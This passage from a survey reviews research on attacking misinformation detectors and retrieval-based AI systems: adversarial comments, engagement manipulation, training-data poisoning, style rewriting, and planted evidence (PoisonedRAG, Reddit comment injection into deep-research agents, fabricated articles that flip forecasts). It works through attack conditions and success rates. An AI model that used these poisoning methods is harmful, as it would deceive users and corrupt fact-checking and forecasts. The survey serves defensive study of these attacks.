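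These detectors were weak, with accuracies between 61% and 78% before any attack. The headline figure also applies only to new articles with no comments yet, and to an attacker and defender who trained on the same data. A much simpler attack, copying a genuine comment from a related article that already had the desired label, succeeded 64% to 82% of the time, so much of the vulnerability came from detectors giving a single comment too much weight. On articles that already had comments, generated comments still succeeded at least 80% of the time when the attacker planted two for every five genuine ones, though the attacker in that test had full access to the detector.

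Le and colleagues tried filtering out comments that were misspelled or off-topic. The filter stopped most of the older attacks, which relied on odd spellings, but it was less effective against MALCOM's comments. Its spelling check also threw out about a third of the genuine comments in the test, because people make typos on social media. Human reviewers correctly identified generated comments 61% of the time, but with only 46 responses, the result could have been chance.

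Sharing patterns are harder to fake because they involve many accounts. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, attacked detectors built on graph neural networks, which judge a post partly by the accounts that shared it and what else those accounts shared. The attacker uses accounts that have already shared the false story to share reliable news as well. This links the false story to reliable posts and makes it look more credible to the detector, without changing the story or the list of accounts that shared it.

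The team simulated three kinds of accounts working together: cheap bots with almost no history, "cyborg" accounts that people and software run jointly, and paid crowd workers with long records of sharing real news. For political stories that PolitiFact had checked, they used 100 bots, 50 cyborgs and 20 crowd workers in a network of 276,277 users. A learning algorithm chose what each account shared.

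The results depended heavily on the type of network. After the attack, one common design, the graph convolutional network, misclassified 92% of the targeted false stories from PolitiFact, while two others misclassified 33% and 28%. Random sharing by the same accounts produced error rates of 45%, 14% and 13%. But these rates count every error after the attack, including any the detectors already made, and the three detectors misclassified between 13% and 20% of PolitiFact posts without an attack, so random sharing may have had no effect on the two more resistant designs.

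The attack worked much less well on widely shared stories. In a test with only crowd-worker accounts, the most vulnerable detector missed 30% of false PolitiFact stories that fewer than ten users had shared, and 6% of those with at least a hundred shares. This is somewhat reassuring, but a platform would most like to catch a false story before it spreads that widely. The simulation let the attacker see the entire network, including which posts were labelled fake.

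Detectors go out of date as topics and language change, so some developers keep retraining them on recent articles. Retraining exposes detectors to another attack, data poisoning, which also threatens general language models. *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who wants the detector to reject a particular true article but can't alter that article. The attacker adds mislabelled examples to the new training data, either copies of the target article labelled "fake" or other items that the detector had classified confidently, with their labels reversed. Retraining on these examples may shift the detector's boundary between real and fake far enough that it classifies the true article as fake.

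This is a position paper, and its experiment used generated numbers instead of news. The team generated 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, labelled those on one side of 0.5 fake, and trained two simple statistical models to find the dividing line. The simpler model was more easily misled by reversed labels on confident examples. The more flexible one could fit around those labels but was more vulnerable to mislabelled copies of the target. The experiment shows that the idea is coherent, but not how many poisoned articles a real detector could withstand. It also assumes that the attacker can get false labels accepted, which would be the difficult part on a platform that relies on professional fact-checkers.

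### Detecting machines instead of falsehood

When language models became good enough to write whole news stories, some researchers began looking for signs that a machine had written a text. The best-known early system is Grover, which Zellers and colleagues described in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Grover could write an article to fit a given headline, date, author and website, and people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team also turned Grover into a detector, which distinguished Grover's articles from real human-written news with 92% accuracy. The best other detector they tried reached 73%.

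In that experiment every machine-written article counted as fake and every human-written one as real, so a detector could score well by telling machine writing from human writing, without assessing whether an article was true. Schuster and colleagues made this objection in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020). Stylometry is the study of writing style, often to establish who wrote a text. It can help catch human liars because people tend to write differently when they are trying to deceive, but a language model's style stays much the same whether its output is true or false.

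Schuster and colleagues built two datasets in which a language model helped produce both honest and false writing, one by completing texts and the other by editing them. Detectors that relied on style could often tell that a machine had been involved, but not whether it had introduced a falsehood. People now commonly use language models to draft, translate or tidy honest articles. A detector that treats machine authorship as a sign of fakery will flag those articles, and it will also miss lies that people write themselves. Detecting machine authorship is still useful for other purposes, such as exposing a text that impersonates a particular journalist.

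### When a language model does the rewriting

The attacks in BODEGA changed a few words at a time. A language model can now rewrite a whole article in another style without changing its claims. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) puts the cost at cents per article, and cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which such rewriting cut detectors' F1 score by up to about 38%. F1 combines the share of fake articles a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

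One response is to train the detector on rewritten articles. Wu and colleagues' SheepDog does this with a fixed set of styles. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes AdStyle, a system that searches for new ones. In each of ten training rounds, a language model proposes 30 ways to restyle an article, and the system tries them on a small sample. It picks three that confuse the current detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another, then adds articles rewritten in those styles to the training data under their original labels. After each round, the system gives the language model the results to guide its next proposals.

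The team measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake article a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On PolitiFact stories, an ordinary detector scored 0.936 on the original articles and 0.855 after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them in the styles of four news outlets. On the rewritten articles, SheepDog scored 0.901 and AdStyle scored 0.940, slightly above the ordinary detector's score on the originals. AdStyle's score fell to about 0.883 when it received no feedback on its earlier proposals.

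AdStyle kept most of its advantage when the attacker used a different language model, Gemini Pro, with an average AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.831 for the ordinary detector. It also stayed ahead when the attacker explicitly told the model to evade detection. The benefit was much smaller on GossipCop's celebrity stories, where AdStyle raised the score under attack from 0.845 to 0.872, but rewriting had lowered the ordinary detector's score there by only about 0.02.

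A general-purpose language model asked to judge articles without being trained for the task did less well. In the same PolitiFact tests, GPT-4 scored 0.78 on the original articles and between 0.60 and 0.71 on the rewritten ones. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so those scores are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would do.

Newer evidence isn't encouraging, though. *A Layer-wise Study* tested three off-the-shelf language models and tracked their predictions from one internal layer to the next. Style rewriting made the models confidently wrong, and under the strongest attack their accuracy fell significantly below chance. The failure appeared in the upper layers, which normally correct earlier mistakes. If a platform sends only uncertain cases to human fact-checkers, these confident errors would never reach them. The largest commercial systems may behave differently, but the public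 can't test them this way because the method requires access to a model's internals.

A rewriter can also change more than style. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) studies changes in emotional tone, which its authors believe nobody had examined for this purpose. *MANTIS* (2026) covers writing style, emotion and the framing of the story, and warns that a detector hardened against one kind of change may still fail against another. For each article, its method trains the detector on whichever rewritten version gives it the most trouble. The extra work all happens in training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before.

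Style-augmented training therefore improves detection when an attacker rewords a known kind of false story, but it was tested under favourable conditions. Park and colleagues split each dataset into training and test articles, so the detector had already seen stories from the same collection, with many of the same subjects and people. It would have much less to recognise in a fabricated article about a merger that nobody had written about before.

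Their attacks also kept every article's facts intact, whereas Zhou and colleagues had changed the facts and kept the style. Training a detector to classify an article the same way however it is worded doesn't help it detect that someone has replaced "profit" with "loss". To detect that, it would need to compare the article with the company's accounts or another report.

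## What happens when question-answering and fact-checking systems read planted evidence?

Some systems check a claim against other documents, which a style-based detector does not do. Their verdicts depend on whether those documents are true. Suppose a company made a profit, but the archive contains a fabricated report of a loss. A system that reads the report correctly will reject the true claim that the company made a profit.

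Much of the research on automated fact-checking uses FEVER, a set of 185,445 claims that people wrote and labelled using Wikipedia. A FEVER system finds documents related to a claim, selects the most relevant sentences from them, and then classifies the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. None of these steps tests whether the sentences are true, because FEVER was built on the assumption that everything in its copy of Wikipedia is true.

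### Fabricated evidence for false claims

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, dropped that assumption. They used Grover, the news-writing model described earlier, to write ten articles about each test claim, and added nearly a million of its passages to an archive of 5.4 million. The correct label for every test claim was either "refuted" or "not enough information", so the attack worked if the system answered "supported".

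One claim was that Starrcade, an annual wrestling event, began in 1988. This is false, since Wikipedia lists the 1988 event as the sixth. Grover generated text describing Starrcade as a monthly event held in Boston between 1988 and 2003. The text contradicts "annual" in the claim but gives the same false starting date.

In a second attack, the team altered genuine articles instead of adding new documents. A program reworded each claim and appended the new sentence to a relevant article, as a vandal might on Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of claims that three leading systems labelled correctly.

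| Evidence in the archive | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 73.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Fabricated articles, at most one sentence retrieved | 34.8 | 34.1 | 60.9 |
| Fabricated articles, no limit | 28.6 | 29.0 | 51.9 |
| Reworded claim added to genuine articles | 32.6 | 37.2 | 52.7 |

A single fabricated sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy. Du and colleagues tested whether the planted sentences lowered accuracy only by pushing useful ones out of the results. When they put random genuine sentences in the same places, accuracy fell by about 7%, compared with about 30% for the fabricated ones.

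Planted evidence hurt the systems less when the archive also contained evidence against the claim. MLA lost 7 percentage points on claims that Wikipedia refuted, but 41 points on claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted. The other two systems showed a weaker version of this pattern. Germain's hot-dog page also had almost no competing evidence.

Ordinary web content did much less harm. Adding 74 million documents from online news that shared keywords with the claims lowered the accuracy of the two systems tested by only about 3 points. Nearly every claim matched at least one of these documents, but the systems seldom selected sentences from them because few addressed the exact point in dispute, whereas Grover's articles were generated to do so.

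The attacker in these experiments knew exactly which claim the system would check. For about 20% of claims, Grover copied the claim outright, which makes the match unrealistically close. The team also assumed that the FEVER systems' document search would find the planted articles if their titles named the right people or things. The losses in the table therefore show the effect of suitable evidence once it is in place, but give little indication of how hard it is to plant.

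A smaller, more realistic test used claims about Covid-19 that had circulated on Reddit, with evidence from Google searches. Accuracy on false claims fell from 83.8% to 69.4% after the team added fabricated articles.

In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) extended this work into a taxonomy of attacks on evidence. They varied what the attacker knew, including whether the attacker had access to the models that retrieve and judge the evidence. They also warned that human supervision is not a complete safeguard, because human fact-checkers need the same sources that the attacker corrupts.

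### Distorted passages beside the originals

Question-answering systems have the same weakness. For *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021), Pan, Kan and colleagues built an archive of one million genuine Wikipedia passages and added distorted copies of about 2,000 of them. In one copy, the 2016 Super Bowl took place in Denver in December 2015 instead of California in February 2016. The originals stayed in the archive, so the correct answer was always available.

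Crowdworkers wrote one distorted version of each passage, and a language model wrote up to ten more by each of two methods. The question-answering system retrieved five passages, and a separate model, the reader, extracted an answer from them. With a clean archive, the best of five readers gave exactly the right answer to 62.3% of questions. Adding the crowdworkers' passages reduced that to 58.2%, and adding all of the roughly 40,000 distorted passages reduced it to 48.1%.

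In a further test, the attacker knew the questions, and the language model changed only the phrases that answered them. Knowing the questions helped the attacker more than volume did, as the score fell to 29.5% with only 10,101 passages, about a quarter as many.

When Pan and colleagues replaced a simple keyword search with ColBERT, which compares meanings, the score on the clean archive rose from 62.3% to 67.5%. Under the attack aimed at known questions, however, ColBERT scored slightly lower than keyword search, at 28.9% compared with 29.5%. A distorted passage is about the same subject as the original, so a tool that is better at finding relevant passages is also better at finding distorted ones.

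The team then gave crowdworkers 500 questions, each with the genuine passage and three distorted versions of it. The crowdworkers answered 69.1% correctly, compared with 86.6% when the other three passages were unrelated. The best reader model did somewhat better, with 75.0% correct when the other passages were distorted versions and 87.3% when they were unrelated. Both the people and the models had only the text to judge by. SQuAD's questions are also mostly simple and about names, dates and places, which makes them easy to attack, and the team warns that its figures may overstate the effect on harder questions.

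### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Du and Pan mainly measured lost accuracy, so any wrong answer counted. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set the attacker the harder goal of making a retrieval-augmented system give one chosen wrong answer to one chosen question.

As before, let q be the question, D the archive, A the set of planted texts and a* the answer the attacker wants. The retriever converts every text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and returns the k texts whose numbers are most similar to those for q. Call that set E(q; D ∪ A). The attack succeeds if

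LLM(q, E(q; D ∪ A)) = a*.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for each planted text p:

- Retrieval condition: p is in E(q; D ∪ A), so that the model receives it.
- Generation condition: LLM(q, {p}) = a*, so that the model gives the chosen answer when p is the only text it has.

The generation condition approximates what the attacker needs. A text that by itself leads the model to produce a* is more likely to do so when other texts are present, but it might not.

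In one example, an attacker wants a system to answer "Tim Cook" when asked "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and plants a short report that Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. The system retrieves only five passages, so the report must outrank enough genuine passages about OpenAI's management to be among them. A report that Cook was leaving Apple, with no mention of OpenAI, would probably not be retrieved. The planted text must also lead the model to answer "Tim Cook". Text that only repeated the question would rank very highly, but it would give the model no reason to say "Cook" because it names nobody.

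The team tested each half separately on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote the answers. Texts that only repeated the question filled all five places in the search results but produced the chosen answer for only 3% of questions. False reports written without regard to the search filled 48% of the places and succeeded for 69% of questions. Texts designed for both conditions filled 96% of the places and succeeded for 97% of questions.

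#### What the attacker needs

The attacker in these tests can't read the archive or query the model. In the blackbox version the attacker doesn't know the retriever either, while in the whitebox version the attacker has the retriever's internal parameters. Having the parameters made little difference. With PaLM 2, the blackbox attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of questions on three datasets, and the whitebox attack for 97%, 94% and 90%.

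The attacker needs to know the question in advance, though not its exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the blackbox attack succeeded on between 79% and 93% of them. Most importantly, the attacker must be able to put texts into the archive. The paper suggests doing this by editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or acting as an insider at a company, but its experiments insert the texts directly.

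The archives held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, and the team planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset. In a further test on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the black-box attack succeeded for at least 94% of questions. Five texts can be enough because the size of the archive matters much less than the number of texts that compete for the same question, and an archive of 21 million passages can hold only a handful about who runs OpenAI.

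The system also retrieved exactly five texts, as many as the attacker had planted. In most runs the model therefore received five planted texts that agreed with one another and no genuine ones. The success rate was lower when fewer of the five were planted. When the system retrieved fifty texts, about a tenth of them planted, the attack succeeded for 41% of questions on HotpotQA, one of the three datasets. That is far below 99%, but still high given how few of the texts were planted.

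The model's instructions, which were to answer from the supplied passages and to say "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there, probably also helped the attacker. A model that follows them can hardly avoid answering "Tim Cook" after reading five reports that give that answer. The results therefore measure how the whole system behaves under a common set-up, not what the model would conclude if it were free to disagree with the passages.

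The planted texts had almost no effect on unrelated questions. In the blackbox test, 0.3% of 1,000 such questions retrieved a planted text, and none of the answers changed. An operator who spot-checked the system with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing wrong.

#### Beyond the basic design

The attack also worked on fact-checking. The team chose a wrong verdict for each of 100 claims from FEVER, and the system returned that verdict for 97 of them in the blackbox test. Self-RAG and CRAG, two more elaborate designs, assess retrieved passages before using them, but the blackbox attack still succeeded for 73% to 87% of questions. These designs mostly check whether a passage is relevant to the question, and the planted texts were highly relevant.

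The attack succeeded less often against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering. It worked on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three datasets. Part of the improvement may be because the agent wrote its own search queries, which the planted texts matched less closely.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) relaxes PoisonedRAG's assumption that an attacker can plant several texts per question. It studies an attacker who can plant only one and so can't fill the retrieved results.

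*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen attacks and seven defences on the same five standard question-answering datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard datasets and much worse on the expanded ones. This suggests that the success rates in the original papers depend heavily on the test data, so a figure such as 97% may not hold for a system with a different archive. More advanced system designs, including agents, remained susceptible.

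### A comment that a research agent reads

In all these experiments, the researchers put the false text directly into an archive. On the open web, search engines may ignore a new page, but a study from Cornell Tech suggests that an attacker could add text to a page that already appears in search results.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. They found that different questions on the same topic often led to the same pages, many of which anyone could edit or comment on, so running many searches does not necessarily protect against one bad page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for eleven different product-comparison questions.

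The study used 176 questions in eleven groups, on subjects such as antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling an internet contract. Three open-source agents retrieved between 17% and 23% of their pages from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook.

To avoid polluting the real web, the team intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. Their software added a short passage recommending an invented product or business, but only when a result came from the target page. In one run the passage praised "Sol Azteca", an Austin restaurant that doesn't exist. The agent's report recommended it alongside real restaurants and cited the Reddit page.

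The test had two main versions. In the first, the software added about 13 words to the short excerpt that the search engine showed for one page. In the second, it added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, using three target pages. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short excerpt, one page** | | | |
| Exposure | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
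| Reports naming the invented entity, all runs | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Reports naming it, exposed runs only | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |
| **Full threads, three pages** | | | |
| Exposure | 35.7 | 75.6 | 61.7 |
| Reports naming the invented entity, all runs | 18.8 | 30.7 | 18.3 |
| Reports naming it, exposed runs only | 52.5 | 40.6 | 29.7 |

No report named the entity unless the agent had received the planted text. The overall rate is therefore the share of runs in which the agent received the text, multiplied by the share of those exposed runs in which the report named the entity. These two factors correspond to PoisonedRAG's two conditions. For Co-STORM, the overall rate was 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the attacker's content 38–51% of the time, but that range is the share of exposed runs in which the report named the entity. Across all runs, the share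 was 22–37%.

The first version of the test makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, because a search engine might leave a new comment at the bottom of a long thread out of its excerpt. The second version doesn't depend on the excerpt, and the attack still worked when the planted words made up less than 4% of the retrieved text. In both versions, though, the team chose its target pages from those that the same agents had already retrieved for the same questions. An outsider would have to use ordinary searches to guess which pages these were. The team also didn't test whether moderators would delete the comment before a search engine indexed it.

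A report also counted as a success if it mentioned the invented name anywhere, which is a weaker result than a first-place recommendation. As in the earlier tests on invented topics, no other page could contradict the planted claims, so the results don't show what would happen to a false claim about a well-documented company.

How often the planted content reached the final report depended heavily on the topic. In the short-excerpt test, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in only 0% to 30%. The team suggests that the model treats an unknown cryptocurrency with more scepticism, which is plausible but untested. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the target page, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominated the search results.

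A follow-up test used 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, many about substances with little evidence behind them. Co-STORM received the planted text in 21.5% of runs and named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell added this test after moderators reported similar spam on their forums.

The study reached the news in June 2026. SecurityLab covered it under the headline *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?") (Antipov, 2026). The agents did use GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, but the team never attacked ChatGPT or any other commercial research product, since that would have meant publishing false content. It could only count the sources that commercial products cited. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-generated pages, and OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4%,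 or three citations in 176 reports. OpenAI's product may be less exposed, or it may read such pages without citing them.

None of these experiments tested an agent that checks news claims by searching the live web. PoisonedRAG attacked fact-checking that relied on a fixed archive, and the Cornell team attacked web searches for products and advice. An agent that checked news would probably face both kinds of attack, and for a recent event it might find few other reports to compare with a planted one.

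### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A language model also learns facts in training, so planted text may contradict a correct answer the model would otherwise have given. When Du and colleagues fabricated all the evidence, CorefBERT still labelled 27% of refuted claims correctly, compared with 15% of the claims that Wikipedia didn't settle. They suggest that the underlying language model had learned during training that some of the refuted claims were false. But the evidence Grover generated may also have been weaker for the refuted claims, and MLA's two figures were almost equal, at 30% and 28%.

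In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues recorded the answers models gave from memory, then gave the models coherent passages that supported different answers. Models usually adopted a passage's answer when it was the only evidence, but tended to keep their original answer when they also received evidence for it. Similarly, the PoisonedRAG attack was strongest when planted texts filled the context and weaker when genuine passages were also present.

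However, Du and colleagues point out that memorized knowledge isn't always an advantage, because false information a model learned in training can outweigh a correct document.

#### Does the source matter?

People often settle a conflict between documents by asking who wrote them. The experiments with planted archives provide little evidence about whether models do this, because they gave the models little information about where the documents came from. PoisonedRAG's model, for example, received the passages with no publisher or date attached.

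For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions and examined which ones the models followed. A page's relevance to the question had a large effect, while features that people tend to value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, had much less. Antipov explains the Reddit results similarly, saying that models often judge a text by how closely it matches the query rather than by how reliable its source is.

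Relevance is a poor basis for trust because an attacker can easily make a text relevant. Scientific references and a neutral tone are also easy to fake, so a model that gave them more weight wouldn't necessarily be safer. For that, it would need evidence about the source that the attacker couldn't write into the page.

#### Are newer models more resistant?

Stronger models were not reliably safer in these studies. In PoisonedRAG's black-box tests, the attack succeeded against GPT-4 for 97%, 93% and 92% of questions on the three datasets, and against the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a far weaker model, for 97%, 98% and 96%. Better reading ability doesn't help much when nearly all the evidence is false and the model is instructed to use it.

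In Pan's experiments, the most accurate of the five readers lost the least accuracy when given one genuine passage and three distorted ones. But it lost the most points when the system had to search the polluted archive itself, under the attack aimed at known questions.

All of these models are old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. Current models may be better at detecting disagreement between sources, or at searching again when a claim looks odd. The live tests on invented topics described earlier don't show whether they are, because no genuine page contradicted the planted one.

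Better memory would help little with news in any case, because a model can't recall events from after its training ended, such as a merger that collapsed this morning. For recent events it has to rely on the documents it finds, as a forecasting system that reads the news nearly always does.

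## How far can a fabricated article move a forecast or a trade?

A news-reading forecaster is a retrieval-augmented system that answers with a probability or a predicted number. Suppose someone asks one whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, will become insolvent in 2025. The system writes several search queries, retrieves articles published before the day of the question, drops those it rates irrelevant and summarises the rest. A language model then estimates the probability several times from the summaries, and the system reports the median.

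In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built a forecaster that draws on an archive of articles and used it to estimate the probability that Tether would become insolvent. Tether stayed solvent, but the estimate rose from 0.15 to 0.95 after they added five fabricated articles about its finances to the archive.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, then

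Brier score = (p − y)².

Lower scores are better. On the Tether question, the clean forecast scored 0.15² = 0.0225 and the attacked one scored 0.95² = 0.9025. Events with a probability of 0.15 do sometimes happen, so a single score means little, and researchers average over many questions. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Lu and Zhang used 500 questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. The answer was yes for 75 of them (15%). A forecaster that ignored the news and always gave a probability of 0.15 would have had a squared error of 0.85² = 0.7225 on each of those 75 questions and 0.15² = 0.0225 on each of the other 425, for an average of about 0.13.

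None of the three forecasters did as well as the constant answer of 0.15, even on clean runs. Two used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The plain version scored 0.250, no better than answering 0.5 every time. A "calibrated" version, which had a stricter relevance filter and instructions to respect base rates, scored 0.184. The third used Hermes-3, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family, and scored 0.226. The constant answer has the benefit of hindsight, but prediction-market prices from the same dates scored 0.074 without it.

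Reading the news had made the scores worse. Without articles, plain Qwen scored 0.159 and Hermes 0.192. The models tended to raise their estimates as they received more articles, from an average of 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. These forecasters were easy to attack, and their results are weak evidence of how a good forecaster would respond.

### One article against a small model

The archive held 17.4 million articles from about 10,600 publishers, and each forecast could use only those that a web crawler had collected in the previous 60 days. Lu and Zhang used the crawler's dates because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029, and a misdated article could have revealed the outcome. Their attacker could add articles to the archive but could not see the search queries or change the model.

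The main measure was the reversal rate, the share of forecasts starting on the other side of 0.5 from the attacker's goal that moved to the attacker's side. When the attacker wanted a yes, the reversal rate for the plain Qwen forecaster was 56% with one fabricated article, 70% with three, 74% with five and 89% with ten. Five articles written by Qwen also produced a reversal rate of 76% in Hermes, so the attacker didn't need to know which model the target used.

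Some of those forecasts would have moved anyway. When the pair ran the plain forecaster twice with no injected content, 12% of forecasts crossed 0.5 by chance. Adding five neutral machine-written articles, which gave both sides of each question equal weight, moved 30% of eligible forecasts up to yes and 17% down to no. Subtracting that 30% from the 74% for five one-sided articles leaves 44 percentage points attributable to their slant. The 56% for a single article has no matching control, because the neutral test always used five articles.

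The articles meant to be neutral weren't entirely so. The one about Tether reported subpoenas from regulators and a past reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion. If many were like this, subtracting their effect understates the effect of the one-sided articles.

Changing the publisher's name made almost no difference. Five articles raised the average probability by 0.215 when attributed to major news agencies, 0.212 when attributed to obscure websites and 0.214 when attributed to the outlets most common in the archive. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores who published a report. But the model forecasts from bullet-point summaries, and if those left out the publisher's name, it could not have affected the forecast.

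The calibrated forecaster was more accurate on clean runs, but its forecasts moved further under attack. Its strict filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the fabricated ones, which looked highly relevant because they were written for the question. On average, fabricated articles made up 3.7 of the 5 documents it kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the plain version.

### Do current models resist?

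In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran a similar attack on five much newer models: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, a model that was not being tested wrote one fabricated article supporting a direction the researchers had fixed in advance.

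One question was how Disney's shares would move over the next five days. Without any fabricated content, a system using several forecasts predicted a rise of 1.4%. The team then added an article about an invented $2.5 billion fine from the US Federal Trade Commission. The system found the article through its own searches and predicted a fall of 2.4%.

The study measured the effect in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. In one test, the team put the article at the top of the model's context to measure its effect once the model had read it. In the other, they added the article to the archive and let the system search as usual, so the attack could also fail if the search didn't return the article.

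When the fabricated article was already in context, 82% of stock forecasts and 74% of market forecasts that had opposed it reversed. The stock figure pools the three models that ran every experiment, and the rate across all five models ranged from 75% to 97%. By comparison, 17% of stock forecasts reversed by chance when a clean run was repeated, and 5% of market forecasts reversed without the article. Sports questions had the lowest reversal rate, at 51%, while the rate for politics questions reached 88%.

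The stock articles had an advantage over the market articles because the team kept only those that had already moved a separate model in the intended direction. A real attacker could run the same check. The market articles didn't have to pass this check, although another model had reviewed their direction and strength.

A more serious objection is that many of the clean stock forecasts were close to zero, so a small push could change their sign. The team looked at 83 questions where the clean forecast pointed the opposite way from what the attacker wanted and predicted a move large enough to act on. One fabricated article still reversed 76% of those forecasts.

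#### When the system does its own searching

The second test compared a forecaster that searches once with copies of two systems that search many times. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses ten agents that search separately and a supervisor that reviews their forecasts. xAI's Grok system averages eight independent forecasts. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt both from public descriptions and connected them to their own archive. The values in the table are percentages.

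| | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single search** | | | | |
| Reversal, article placed in context | 80 | 51 | 88 | 83 |
| Exposure, own search | 17 | 23 | 33 | 28 |
| Reversal, own search | 33 | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| **AIA Forecaster** | | | | |
| Reversal, article placed in context | 54 | 31 | 63 | 62 |
| Exposure, own search | 88 | 88 | 98 | 89 |
| Reversal, own search | 33 | 22 | 63 | 46 |
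| **Grok system** | | | | |
| Reversal, article placed in context | 93 | 33 | 77 | 69 |
| Exposure, own search | 90 | 85 | 97 | 83 |
| Reversal, own search | 41 | 26 | 74 | 57 |

The single-search forecaster and the AIA Forecaster both reversed 33% of opposing stock forecasts, but for different reasons. On the full set of stock questions, the single-search forecaster reversed 76% of opposing forecasts when it found the article and 20% when it didn't. The 20% is a floor, caused by ordinary variation between runs. With exposure of 17%, those rates predict

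0.17 × 76% + 0.83 × 20% ≈ 30%,

which is close to the observed 33%. More than half of that comes from runs that never retrieved the article. The AIA Forecaster nearly always retrieved it, so the article probably accounts for most of its 33%.

The exposure figure of about 90% counts every case in which at least one of the ten agents or eight runs found the article, even if the others did not. An article that reaches one agent has less influence than one placed at the top of every agent's first search results, as in the forced test. That may be why the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts in the forced test but only 33% when it searched for itself.

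The choice of model also affects the comparison between the two larger systems. In the table, the Grok system runs Grok 4.20, the most easily moved model on stock questions, while the AIA Forecaster runs the three others that completed every experiment. When both ran those three models with the article in context, the Grok system reversed 60% of opposing stock forecasts, close to the AIA Forecaster's 54%. When both ran Grok 4.20, the rates were 93% for the Grok system and 96% for the AIA Forecaster.

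The effect was also weaker for longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of ForecastBench stock questions, an article placed in the single-search forecaster's context reversed 72% of the seven-day forecasts that had opposed it and 54% of the thirty-day ones.

### Do more articles help?

The two papers' results seem to conflict on whether adding more fabricated articles strengthens the attack. Lu and Zhang found that going from one article to ten raised the reversal rate from 56% to 89%. In Zhang and Stadie's test of a single-search forecaster, going from one article to eight reworded copies raised exposure only from 21% to 28%, and the reversal rate barely changed, from 28% to 29%.

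Much of the difference probably comes from what the extra articles said. Lu and Zhang varied the angle of their articles. Zhang and Stadie's eight were versions of the same text, so a search that missed one was likely to miss the others. When Zhang and Stadie instead planted four articles that covered the same invented event from different angles, exposure rose from 25% to 59%. The reversal rate also rose, from 26% to 42%, but with only 44 questions that gain could be chance.

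The plain version of their forecaster also kept more documents, up to ten, so each extra fabricated article could enlarge the attacker's share of what the model read. Zhang and Stadie's single-search forecaster read only five passages. With one fabricated article at the top of those five, confident forecasts reversed 76% of the time, and adding two more did not change that rate.

Lu and Zhang's search found 84% of the planted articles, while Zhang and Stadie's closest equivalent, which also searched by meaning, found its article in only 2% of runs. Archive size can't explain the lower rate, since Zhang and Stadie's archives were thousands of times smaller. Lu and Zhang's system ran six searches and considered more results. Its planted articles may also have had fewer competitors on narrow questions such as Tether's solvency, whereas Zhang and Stadie's archives contained many recent reports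 about the companies in question. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the reason for the gap is unknown.

### Two fabricated articles that disagree

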